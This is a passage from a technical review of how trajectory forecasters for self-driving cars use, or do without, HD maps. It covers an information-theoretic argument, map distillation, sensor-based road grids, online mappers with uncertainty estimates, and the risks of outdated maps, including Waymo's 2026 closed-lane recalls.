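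$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid S, M)}{q(Y \mid S)}\right].$$

Multiplying and dividing by $p(Y \mid S)$ inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid S, M)}{p(Y \mid S)}\right]}_{I(Y;\,M \mid S)} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid S)}{q(Y \mid S)}\right]}_{\text{the forecaster's own error}}.$$

The right-hand part is never negative, and it is zero when the forecaster outputs the true average over roads, $p(Y \mid S) = \sum_m p(m \mid S)\,p(Y \mid S, m)$. Better training can shrink it. The left-hand part does not contain $q$, so no change to the position-only forecaster affects it. The left-hand part is the conditional mutual information between the map and the future, given the tracks, which is how much information the map adds about the future once the tracks are known.

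For example, suppose that half of all junctions have a road to the left, that 40% of cars take it where it exists, and that the cars' tracks before the junction look the same whether or not it does. Overall, 20% of cars turn left, so the best forecast from positions alone is a 20% chance of a left turn at every junction. With a map, the best forecast is 40% where the road exists and 0% where it doesn't.

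| What happens | Share of cars | Position-only: probability given to it | Loss | With map: probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left road exists, car turns left | 20% | 0.2 | 2.32 bits | 0.4 | 1.32 bits |
| Left road exists, car does not turn left | 30% | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 0.6 | 0.74 bits |
| No left road | 50% | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Average | | | 0.72 bits | | 0.49 bits |

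The gap is about 0.24 bits per car, but the map doesn't always help. In the middle row, the position-only forecaster scores better.

The 20% forecast is also perfectly calibrated, since one car in five does turn left, so a calibration test over all junctions would not reveal a problem. But if the forecast is for an oncoming car whose left turn would cross the path of the car making the forecast, 20% is half the true risk at one junction and a false alarm at the other.

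Distance scores can also fail to reflect the loss. Because minFDE ignores wrong modes, a position-only forecaster with six modes can include a left turn at every junction without increasing its error. The error rises only when the forecaster can't determine the shape of the turn or runs out of modes. Suppose the turning car may end at (15, 12) m or (20, 12) m, depending on where the side road begins. A single left-turn mode aimed between the two endpoints is 2.5 m from both, which counts as a miss. Covering both endpoints takes two of the six modes, while a forecaster with a map needs one. The minFDE gaps in the earlier tables may therefore understate what the map contributes.

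The average over roads also depends on where the training data came from. In a town where 80% of junctions have a left road, 32% of cars would turn left, but a mapless forecaster trained on the first town would still predict 20%. The map-based forecast would stay correct if drivers behaved the same way.

The argument is a comparison between ideal forecasters. Real map-based forecasters fall short of the ideal, so GCERT can beat some of them. HGO, a map-based forecaster, has a minFDE of 1.45 m in Xiong and colleagues' table.

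### Reading the road from other cars

Other vehicles can reveal the road. If a car ahead has just turned left, a left road exists, and the two junctions no longer produce the same tracks. The formula already accounts for this evidence because $S$ includes the neighbours' tracks. Good evidence makes the left-hand part smaller.

Seeing other cars may not shrink the gap much. Suppose an earlier car has visibly taken the left road at half of the junctions that have one. There, the position-only forecaster can give the correct 40%. Only a third of the remaining junctions have a left road, so its best forecast for them falls to 13%. The average gap shrinks by only about a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.18 bits, and where a left road exists but no car has been seen taking it, the forecast is further from the truth than before.

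In *Tracing the Influence of Predecessors on Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Cheng and Yang started from LAformer, a forecaster that relies heavily on lanes from an HD map. They replaced its lane module with one that looks for predecessors, meaning neighbours whose path the target seems likely to follow. During training, the predecessor at each future moment is the neighbour closest to where the target actually went. An attention layer learns to estimate, from the observed tracks, how likely each neighbour is to be that predecessor. The features of the two most likely neighbours then go to the part of the network that produces the paths. Using three made the results worse, probably because it brought in irrelevant cars.

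| LAformer on nuScenes, 6-second horizon | minADE, five paths | minADE, ten paths |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 1.57 m | 1.32 m |
| Predecessors, no map | 1.49 m | 1.19 m |
| HD map | 1.19 m | 0.93 m |
| HD map and predecessors | 1.20 m | 0.93 m |

Five predecessor paths recovered about a fifth of the loss, and ten recovered about a third. They added nothing when the forecaster also had the map, which suggests that they mostly supply facts about the road that a map already holds. The version without a map had already received the same neighbours' tracks, so the improvement came from using them better. Some of the loss in map-removal experiments therefore comes from the forecaster using its data poorly, not from limits in the data.

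When no neighbour qualifies as a predecessor to follow, the method forecasts from past motion alone. Liu, Cheng and Yang found that the few such cases in nuScenes made little difference to the averages, but on a quiet road at night they would make up nearly every case. A predecessor also provides information only about the road it took. In some of the paper's figures, the forecast paths still don't line up with the road.

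### Braking, drift and intent

The target's braking and drift can also point to a left road, but often too late. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s to a turning speed of 5 m/s starts braking 2.5 seconds before the turn, so a forecast made 3 seconds before the turn has only a steady track to work from. Even after the braking starts, the cause could be a red light, a queue or a pedestrian, and a map that shows no left road would rule out a left turn. The small benefit of the map over two seconds in Liu, Liu and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since many manoeuvres are already visible in the track two seconds beforehand.

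A map doesn't reveal a driver's intent, so forecasts remain uncertain even with one. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, an HD map reduced the final error of LaneGCN's single best guess from 3.44 m to 2.96 m and HiVT-64's from 3.27 m to 2.98 m, but both models still missed in nearly half of all cases. In the junction example, the forecaster with a map still incurs a penalty of 0.49 bits because it can't tell which 40% of drivers will turn.

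A driver's intent is uncertain with or without a map, so the information argument is about what the map adds, which is a list of the available options. That list should help most when a forecaster can predict several paths, and the results agree. The map reduced HiVT-64's final error by 9% with one predicted path and by 17% with six. For TPCN the reductions were 4% and 13%, though for LaneGCN they were nearly equal, at 14% and 16%.

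### Roads before lanes

An HD map is far more detailed, but much of what forecasters lose without one may be coarse facts, such as whether there is a road to the left. Schmidt and colleagues tested this with OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers. They gave LaneGCN and HiVT-64 only the course of each road and its connections, with no lanes. In networks of the same size, this undid roughly a third of the increase in LaneGCN's final error three seconds ahead caused by removing the HD map, and two-fifths of the increase in HiVT-64's.

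At six seconds, Liao and colleagues found a larger recovery. Their HiVT-128 had a final error of 4.12 m with no map, 2.24 m with OpenStreetMap and 1.88 m with an HD map, so the road network alone recovered more than four-fifths of the loss. That share is uncertain, because it came from using roads within 125 m of the vehicle. With a radius of 100 m, the error was 3.23 m, which recovers only two-fifths. Liao and colleagues credit the wider view, but a car has to average 60 km/h to travel 100 m in six seconds, so the extra 25 m should rarely matter in city traffic. Some of the difference may come from training.

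Forecasts were clearly better with the HD map than with OpenStreetMap for cars, buses and motorcyclists, which mostly keep to lanes. The two maps gave similar results for pedestrians and cyclists.

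## When the stored map is out of date or wrong

An HD map lowers forecast error when it matches the road, as it did in the experiments so far, but a car in service may have a map that doesn't match. The safety argument against depending on a stored map is that maps do not cover every road, roads change faster than maps are updated, and a forecaster that relies on a wrong map can do worse than one with no map.

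### Roads without a map

Research maps cover very little of the road network. The maps that Chang and colleagues released with Argoverse 1 include about 290 km of lanes, while the United States has more than six million kilometres of public road. Company maps cover far more than research maps, but a forecaster that needs lane data still has none where the map ends.

Robotaxi companies deal with gaps in map coverage by choosing where they drive. Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas by November 2026, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. If a car never leaves the mapped area, poor coverage limits the service more than it endangers anyone. It matters more for cars that private owners can take anywhere. Even then, OpenStreetMap covers many roads that no HD map does, and using it recovered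 part of the accuracy that forecasters lost without an HD map, as described in the last section.

### How fast roads change

Wilson and colleagues saw lanes and crosswalks at the same intersection differ between visits, so maps certainly go out of date, but it is harder to establish how often. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) searched thousands of hours of driving by a self-driving fleet for places where the road no longer matched the map. Real changes were infrequent, so they trained their change detectors largely on maps they had altered themselves, and the detectors still worked on real changes.

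Outdated maps can cause frequent problems even when roads rarely change. Suppose one in every thousand 100-metre stretches of road differs from the map. A car that drives 50 km a day covers 500 stretches, so it would encounter an outdated one about every other day. A fleet of 4,000 such cars would have about 2,000 of these encounters a day.

Because outdated stretches are rare, they are hard to detect reliably. Suppose a detector catches 95% of outdated stretches and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each car then gets about five false alarms a day and one true alarm every two days. A car that slowed down at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more real changes.

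A road crew may close a lane for only one night, which is too short for a new survey to help. But crews plan many closures in advance, and a map could include those before they start.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. These incidents concern where Waymo's own cars drove, not how they forecast other vehicles.

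Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in June and amended on 2 July, lists thirteen cases of cars driving into construction zones or closed lanes. In six of them, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. Waymo began updating their software on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

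The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then paused freeway service throughout the United States, and its cars remain off freeways for now. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that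 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy.

None of the official explanations made public so far identifies the map as a cause. Neither the June report that Waymo submitted on 17 June nor its amended version mentions a map, and both leave the cause field blank. They describe the defect as software that entered construction zones because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failed to recognise the zone. NHTSA (2026) also refers to the software in its letter acknowledging the recall. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither Rivers nor Claims Journal mentions a map in describing the November filing.

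As evidence about maps, the case shows only that roads change. A car with no stored map would have had to recognise the same signs and cones. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so a map that included them might have kept the cars out. The counts don't show how often roads change either, because the figure of eleven incidents in 40 days leaves out the closures that the cars handled correctly.

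According to NHTSA, the interim remedy in a separate Waymo recall over flooded roads was to update the vehicles' maps and tighten weather limits. Every affected car had received it by 20 April 2026. Stored maps can therefore also be used to warn a whole fleet.

### Forecasting on altered roads

Bahari and colleagues ran the best-known forecasting experiment, described in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021). They took recorded benchmark scenes and reshaped the road into a single smooth turn, a double turn, or a ripple that bends back and forth. They applied physical limits to keep the new roads driveable, then checked whether the forecast paths left the road.

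Bahari and colleagues could alter more than 60% of the scenes in a way that made the forecasters predict off-road driving. That figure comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't mean that 60% of forecasts fail on ordinary roads. The forecasters usually failed on sharp bends. The researchers also found real places that resembled their altered scenes, which suggests such failures could occur outside the experiment.

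One proposed explanation is that LaneGCN, one of the forecasters, relied mainly on the target's observed track and made little use of the road ahead. Further training on altered scenes made it use the road more and cut off-road forecasts by 30–40%.

Other teams changed the forecaster's design. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes each position by its distance along a lane's centreline and its sideways offset from that line. A car that keeps to its lane has an offset near zero however the road bends, so what the network learns on straight roads carries over to curves. On the altered roads, forecasters using these coordinates adapted well, while the same kinds of forecaster using ordinary x and y coordinates did not. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong centreline, for example when the target was just behind a lane split.

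*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) goes further by building each path as a blend of the left and right road boundaries. Any such blend, such as 30% left and 70% right, lies between the two boundaries. The team altered 100 Argoverse 2 scenes with the same three functions, applying each one 18 times at different strengths. They compared the design with HPTR, a forecaster that also uses a map but is free to predict any path.

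| Forecaster on altered roads | Paths with at least one point off the road | Share of all forecast points off the road |
|---|---|---|
| HPTR | 66% | 26% |
| Boundary-guided | 1.0% | 0.3% |

All three experiments gave the forecaster a correct map of an unfamiliar road, so they do not test what happens when the map is out of date. To test that, researchers would have to change the road but not the map.

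The results still suggest what such a test might find. A forecaster that mostly ignores the map, as LaneGCN did before its extra training, should lose little accuracy when the map goes out of date. The boundary-guided design could lose more because it keeps its paths within the map's boundaries, so if a crew has moved the road, its forecasts will stay on the old one. The forecasters in *Stay on Track* are probably somewhere in between, since they could move far from the centreline when the scene required it.

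### When a wrong map is worse than none

Suppose roadworks shift a lane 3 m to the right, onto the hard shoulder, over a distance of 100 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s completes the shift in five seconds, drifting sideways at 0.6 m/s. After two seconds, its whole observed track shows the drift, so a constant-velocity forecast correctly predicts its position three seconds later. A model that predicts the car will return to the mapped centreline is 3 m off, which counts as a miss.

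A wrong map does this much harm only when it rules out something that drivers are doing. If a lane is closed further ahead and the cars in it have not yet reacted, a map that shows the lane continuing will lead to a forecast of straight driving. A position-only forecaster will probably forecast the same thing, because the tracks don't show the closure either.

The junction example from the last section can show how accurate a map has to be. In that example, half of all junctions have a road to the left, 40% of cars take it where it exists, and the tracks before the junction are identical. We now assume that the map is wrong at a share $\varepsilon$ of junctions, and that it is equally likely to omit a real left road or show one that doesn't exist.

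The position-only forecaster gives a left turn 20% everywhere, and its average log-loss is 0.72 bits whatever the map contains. A second forecaster trusts the map. It gives the turn 40% where the map shows a left road and 1% where it doesn't. (With 0%, a single turn into a missing road would make its loss infinite.) This forecaster loses 0.49 bits at junctions where the map is right and 1.70 where it is wrong, so its average is

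$$0.49\,(1-\varepsilon) + 1.70\,\varepsilon.$$

That exceeds 0.72 only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 19%. Even a forecaster that trusts the map without checking it therefore does better on average than one without a map, unless the map is wrong at nearly one junction in five.

The average loss is a poor guide to safety, though. At junctions where the map is wrong, the forecaster that relies on the map has more than twice the loss of the position-only one, mostly from turns to which it gave a 1% probability. A planner using those forecasts would hardly prepare for the turns. Map errors also cluster, so a map that is wrong at one junction in a thousand across a city may be wrong at most of the junctions inside a construction zone.

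### Using the map as a prior

Defenders of stored maps reply that a car should treat its map as a prior, meaning a starting estimate to check against its sensors, rather than trust it outright. When the two disagree, they say, the car should follow the sensors or drive more cautiously.

In the junction example, a forecaster that accounts for the map's error rate $\varepsilon$ would give the left turn a probability of $0.4(1-\varepsilon)$ where the map shows a road and $0.4\varepsilon$ where it doesn't. If the map is wrong at one junction in ten, these probabilities are 36% and 4%.

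| Average log-loss (bits) | Map wrong at 1% of junctions | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Trusts the map | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Uses the map as a prior | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The third forecaster never does worse on average than the position-only one, provided it uses the correct error rate. If half of all junctions were wrong, the map would carry no information, and the third forecaster would predict 20% everywhere. But a forecaster that applied a city-wide error rate of 1% inside a construction zone, where many junctions differ from the map, would do worse than the trusting one. It would give a turn into an unmapped left road only 0.4%, compared with the trusting forecaster's 1%, and at junctions where the map is wrong it would lose 1.96 bits on average instead of 1.70.

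Sensors can correct the rate on the spot. Suppose the map shows no left road, the chance that it is wrong is 1%, and the own car sees another vehicle turn left there. If the road exists, 40% of cars make that turn. If it doesn't, suppose that one car in a thousand appears to, perhaps because of a tracking error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the map is wrong becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.4}{0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.80,$$

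and the forecast probability that the next car will turn left rises from 0.4% to 32%. One neighbour's track is enough to overrule the map. On an empty road there would be no such track, and the car would have to see the side road for itself.

Waymo's June remedy followed much the same approach, although it concerned the path of Waymo's own cars. According to the recall report, the new software recognised freeway construction zones better and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Cars entered closed lanes again within four months. The public accounts do not explain why, but the speed reduction could not help a car that failed to detect the zone.

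The car also needs a fallback for forecasting. One option is a position-only forecaster. A wrong map can't affect it, but it is less accurate than a forecaster that uses a correct map. Another option is to reconstruct the road layout from cameras and lidar while driving.

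## Learning the road without a stored map at driving time

A forecaster can still draw on knowledge of roads when the car has no map it can trust. One approach is to use maps only during training, so that the forecaster learns what roads usually look like. In the other two, the car observes the road with cameras and lidar as it drives, and gives the forecaster either a grid of learned features or a map that a network draws on the spot. Only the first approach keeps the forecaster position-only, while the other two are map-free in the broader sense. All three need mapped streets for training.

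### A position-only student with a map-based teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the internal features of another, the teacher. In *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding*, Liu, Xing and Wang (2024) used it to build MFTP, a position-only forecaster. The teacher receives tracks and an HD map. The student has the same design without the map-reading modules. They train the teacher first, freeze it, and then train the student on the same scenes.

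Both networks start from each vehicle's displacements, as CRAT-Pred does. The encoder alternates between attention over a vehicle's own earlier time steps and attention across vehicles within 100 m. For each of six modes, three queries then read the encoded track, one at every step, one at every second step and one at every fourth step. A small network fuses them into one trajectory query per mode. The decoder turns each query into a path in three one-second rounds. Decoding in rounds gave a minFDE of 1.30 m in a test with a fifth of the training data, against 1.34 m for producing all three seconds at once.

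The distillation loss compares student and teacher at two points, after the encoder and in each round of the decoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kd}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{j=1}^{NK} \lVert \mathbf{q}_j^{\text{stu}} - \mathbf{q}_j^{\text{tea}} \rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{3NK}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{NK} \lVert \mathbf{f}_{l,j}^{\text{stu}} - \mathbf{f}_{l,j}^{\text{tea}} \rVert.$$

Here $N$ is the number of vehicles, $K$ is the number of modes, $\mathbf{q}_j$ is a trajectory query, and $\mathbf{f}_{l,j}$ holds the features in round $l$ just before the layer that outputs the path. The team adds this loss, with equal weight, to a winner-takes-all path loss and a loss for the modes' probabilities.

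The teacher's features depend on the map, while the student's depend only on the tracks. When the same tracks occur on different roads, the loss therefore pulls the student towards a compromise that favours the more common road. The student can learn how sharply turns usually curve, or which movements of other cars suggest a side road, but it can't determine whether there is a side road at the junction ahead if the tracks don't reveal it.

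The Argoverse 1 test scores, with six paths, show how much distillation adds:

| Forecaster | Input when tested | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Paths on driveable surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT-128 retrained without its map | Positions | 0.91 m | 1.54 m | 20% | – |
| MFTP without distillation | Positions | 0.86 m | 1.43 m | 18% | 94% |
| MFTP | Positions | 0.84 m | 1.38 m | 16% | 96% |
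| MFTP's teacher | Positions and HD map | 0.80 m | 1.22 m | 13% | 99% |

Distillation alone cut minFDE by 5 cm, about a quarter of the gap between the undistilled student and the teacher. The new design mattered more, since its minFDE without distillation was 11 cm lower than HiVT-128's. The share of paths that leave the driveable surface fell from 6% to 4%, the most direct evidence that the student learned road shapes. On the validation set, MFTP's minFDE was 1.07 m with distillation and 1.10 m without, compared with 1.13 m for GCERT, the newer position-only forecaster.

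Without its map input, the trained teacher's minFDE rose to 3.77 m and its miss rate to 56%. A map-based forecaster with the map disconnected is therefore a poor fallback, and a car needs a separate network, such as the student, that has learned to work without a map.

MFTP receives no images, so darkness and glare affect it only through the tracks. A blocked view harms its forecasts by hiding other vehicles. In the smaller training test, removing attention across vehicles raised the undistilled student's minFDE from 1.30 to 1.62 m. If a lorry hides all the traffic ahead, the student can use little besides the target's own motion and the typical roads in its training data. Distillation requires training a second network, the teacher, but adds no computation while driving because the teacher doesn't run in the car.

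### BEVTraj: sampling a top-down grid

*BEVTraj* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the forecaster road information directly from sensor data. An existing network, BEVFusion, combines camera images and lidar points into a top-down grid centred on the car carrying the sensors. Each cell holds a list of learned numbers instead of a label such as "lane line". Kong and colleagues first train this network to mark out road features in the grid, so that the numbers describe the road.

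Most of the grid is irrelevant to any one target, so the forecaster samples it with deformable attention. Given a position $\mathbf{p}$, each attention head reads the grid $\mathbf{B}$ at only six nearby points:

$$\mathbf{o}(\mathbf{p}) = \sum_{m=1}^{6} a_m\,\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{B}(\mathbf{p} + \Delta\mathbf{p}_m).$$

The network recomputes the offsets $\Delta\mathbf{p}_m$ and the weights $a_m$ for each query, and $\mathbf{W}$ is a learned matrix. The eight heads together take 48 samples per position. Attention over the whole grid slowed the decoder from 46 ms to 57 ms and used five times as much memory.

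The encoder places 64 typical endpoints around each of the eight vehicles nearest the target and samples the grid there. The decoder then picks a goal for each of ten modes. A mode $k$ considers 96 fixed candidate positions $\mathbf{p}_i$, gives each a score $s_{k,i}$ based on the grid features there, and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}}_k = \sum_i \alpha_{k,i}\,\mathbf{p}_i, \qquad \alpha_{k,i} = \frac{e^{s_{k,i}/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{s_{k,j}/0.25}}.$$

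Dividing the scores by 0.25 limits the averaging. Suppose two candidates 10 m apart score 2.0 and 1.5. Without the division, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the goal would be 3.8 m from the better candidate. With it, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the goal is 1.2 m away.

To turn a goal into a path, the decoder starts from the stored typical path that ends closest to the goal. It then corrects the path three times, each time after sampling the grid around every point. Finally, it samples the grid along the finished path to set the mode's probability. This last step cut the final error of the top-ranked path on nuScenes from 7.74 to 6.75 m, so it made the ranking of the modes more useful.

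### Results against map-based forecasters

Kong and colleagues tested on nuScenes and on the part of Argoverse 2 that includes camera and lidar recordings, forecasting 6 seconds ahead from 2 seconds of history. They gave the map-based forecasters only the part of the HD map within 50 m of the car carrying the sensors, to match the sensors' range. The table gives minADE over five paths and the final error of the top-ranked path.

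| Forecaster | Source of road information | nuScenes minADE | nuScenes final error | Argoverse 2 minADE | Argoverse 2 final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred | None | 2.29 m | 9.96 m | 1.49 m | 6.28 m |
| GATraj | None | 1.86 m | 10.88 m | 0.82 m | 5.20 m |
| BEVTraj | Cameras and lidar | 1.05 m | 6.75 m | 0.83 m | 5.51 m |
| MTR | HD map | 1.21 m | 6.88 m | 0.86 m | 5.07 m |
| DeMo | HD map | 1.28 m | 5.80 m | 0.77 m | 3.85 m |

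On nuScenes, BEVTraj's minADE was 43% lower than that of GATraj, a forecaster without road information, and lower than that of every map-based forecaster it was compared with. On Argoverse 2, GATraj did better than BEVTraj on four of the five measures. Sensor features therefore helped a great deal on nuScenes but hardly at all on Argoverse 2. One likely reason is that the team tuned BEVTraj's settings on the nuScenes validation set, which was also used for the reported results, and kept them for Argoverse 2.

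The test also left out more than half of the nuScenes targets. A target counted only if at least 80% of its path lay within 35 m of the own car's present position, measured ahead, behind and to each side. If the rule covers the six forecast seconds, a car that starts beside the own car and drives straight ahead qualifies only if it averages less than about 7 m/s. The results give little evidence about faster traffic.

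*SIPTraj* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sensor network as BEVTraj but ties the grid more closely to each vehicle. The motion of nearby vehicles shapes the queries that sample the grid, and attention layers then add the results to each vehicle's features in several stages. The decoder also receives six numbers describing the target's present speed, acceleration, heading and turning. Training penalizes paths with abrupt changes in acceleration or direction. Together, the six numbers and the penalties cut minADE from 1.20 to 1.14 m on the full nuScenes set.

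SIPTraj's minADE is 1.14 m, compared with 1.46 m for BEVTraj and 1.31 m for DeMo with its map. SIPTraj appeared two months before the journal version of BEVTraj, so the comparison is presumably with the 2025 version. The scores for the map-based models match those that Kong and colleagues obtained with the map cut off at 50 m. With a 100 m map, DeMo's minADE was 1.35 m, still higher than SIPTraj's.

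On Argoverse 2, SIPTraj had the lowest error on four of five measures. The paper claims the lowest error on all five, but its table shows that MTR (4.64 m) and Wayformer (4.76 m) had lower final errors for the top-ranked path than SIPTraj (4.84 m). Argoverse 2 doesn't specify targets for this test, so each team chose its own, and the two papers' scores on that dataset are not comparable.

### When the grid has gaps

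When a lorry hides a side road, the grid contains nothing useful about that road. BEVTraj merges several successive lidar sweeps, which can fill in an area that was hidden only briefly. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that distance, darkness and severe weather also degrade the grid, and that their scores mix sensing errors with forecasting errors. Neither team tested forecasting with a failed camera or lidar.

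Sensor errors also reach these forecasters through the tracks. Kong and colleagues converted BEVTraj's forecasts into maps of occupied space and measured their overlap with the space vehicles actually occupied. The score was 78.2 with the dataset's hand-checked tracks and 52.7 with tracks from an automatic detector and tracker. Track errors affect position-only forecasters too, but a degraded sensor corrupts both the tracks and the grid that BEVTraj uses.

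BEVTraj takes 188 ms to make a forecast, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 2.8 m. The sensor network takes about 123 ms of that to build a grid of the car's surroundings. A car that already builds such a grid to detect other vehicles could reuse it, leaving about 65 ms. But BEVTraj forecasts one target at a time, so the remaining work grows with the number of targets.

### Drawing a map and its uncertainty

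An online mapper is a network that builds a local map from sensor data while the car drives. Mappers such as MapTR output lane dividers, road edges and crossings as chains of points, which a forecaster designed for HD maps can use with little change. Developers train mappers to reproduce HD maps, but the resulting maps contain errors, and a forecaster that treats them as exact may base its forecast on a misplaced line. More recent mappers therefore also estimate how uncertain each point is.

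An early method (Gu and colleagues, 2024) treats errors in the x and y directions as independent. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) adds the correlation $\rho$ between them, so the likely positions of a point can form an ellipse tilted along the lane line.

Suppose a lane line runs diagonally, at 45° to both axes. The mapper knows its sideways position to within 10 cm but can place each point along it only to within 1 m. The standard deviations in x and y, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, are then both 0.71 m, and $\rho$ is 0.98. The sideways variance is

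$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2) - \rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y,$$

which gives back the 10 cm. Without $\rho$, the forecaster would receive a sideways uncertainty of 71 cm, seven times too large, for a line whose position is well known.

Zhang and colleagues also asked when uncertainty helps. They compared how much the forecasting car's heading changed over the past two seconds with how much it changed over the next two. The difference is near zero on a straight road or in a steady turn, and large when a car goes from driving straight to turning. In the steadiest 52% of cases, the 2024 uncertainty method made forecasts slightly worse, with a minADE of 0.349 m against 0.347 m for the plain map, a difference that could easily be chance. When the turning changed more, the method reduced the error, as one would expect if road knowledge matters most for a driver who is about to turn.

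Their system therefore makes two forecasts, one with the map's uncertainty and one without, and a small network blends them. On average, the network gave the forecast without uncertainty a weight of 0.82 in steady cases and 0.37 in the others. The network receives only the two forecasts, so if both miss a coming turn, it will probably treat the case as steady. The paper's four example forecasts are all for the system's own car, and the pattern may differ for neighbouring cars.

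The paper's largest reported improvement, 23.6%, is the fall in miss rate for one pairing of a mapper (MapTRv2-Centerline) with a forecaster (DenseTNT), from 20.8% with the 2024 uncertainty method to 15.9%. The miss rate was 17.2% with the plain map, without uncertainty estimates, so much of the 23.6% comes from reversing an increase that the earlier method caused. The improvement over the plain map is 7.5%. MapTR with HiVT shows a steadier benefit, with minFDE over three seconds falling from 0.84 m with the plain map to 0.80 m with the 2024 method and 0.74 m with the full system.

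### Errors shared along a line

Zhang and colleagues still treat the errors at different points of a line as independent, but a slightly misaligned camera shifts the whole line. Suppose a line has 50 points, each with a sideways error of about 30 cm. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the line's average position is off by about 4 cm, but if all the points share the same error, it is off by about 30 cm.

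Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, model such shared errors. A full table of covariances between 100 coordinates has 10,000 entries, and the team found that training a mapper to predict it directly was unstable. They build the table, $\Sigma$, from two simpler parts instead:

$$\Sigma = \mathbf{D} + \kappa\,\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^{\top}.$$

The diagonal matrix $\mathbf{D}$ holds the independent error of each coordinate. The matrix $\mathbf{L}$ has 100 rows and 24 columns, and each column describes one way the whole line may be wrong, such as a shift or a change in curvature. The mapper outputs 2,500 numbers instead of 10,000. Training starts with $\kappa = 0$ so that the mapper learns independent errors first, and $\kappa$ then increases gradually.

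The table shows HiVT's scores on nuScenes with a 3-second horizon and six paths, using maps from MapTRv2-Centerline.

| Map given to HiVT | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn, no uncertainty | 0.38 m | 0.78 m | 8.5% |
| Drawn, independent errors (2024 method, rerun) | 0.37 m | 0.74 m | 7.6% |
| Drawn, shared errors | 0.34 m | 0.66 m | 5.6% |
| Dataset's own HD map | 0.34 m | 0.65 m | 5.4% |

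With shared errors, the drawn map came within 2% of the HD map on both distance scores and within 4% on the miss rate, although its mean average precision was only 0.59 out of 1. A map can be good enough for a 3-second forecast without being very accurate, but earlier experiments found that road knowledge matters more at longer horizons. Neither Gogoi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report HiVT's score without a map, so it is unclear how much the map contributed here.

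*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in where a map line is from errors in what type it is, such as a road edge drawn as a lane divider. The mapper makes each prediction twice, from image features at different depths of the network, and uses the disagreement between the two as a measure of uncertainty. For the same mapper and forecaster, this method cut minFDE by 10% and the miss rate by 22%.

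### Familiar streets

All these mapping results may be too optimistic because nuScenes revisits the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that more than 80% of nuScenes validation and test samples, and over 40% of those in Argoverse 2, lie within 5 m of a training sample. A mapper can therefore score well by recognising a street and recalling its layout, which amounts to storing a map inside the network. Some mappers lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, on a 100-point scale, when tested on streets kept out of the training data.

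No experiment in this section repeats the forecasts on such a split. BEVTraj learns its grid from the same recordings, so the overlap might also help explain why it did much better on nuScenes than on Argoverse 2. Overlap is less of a concern for MFTP's scores, because Argoverse 1 takes its training and test scenes from separate areas.

### When the mapper's view is blocked

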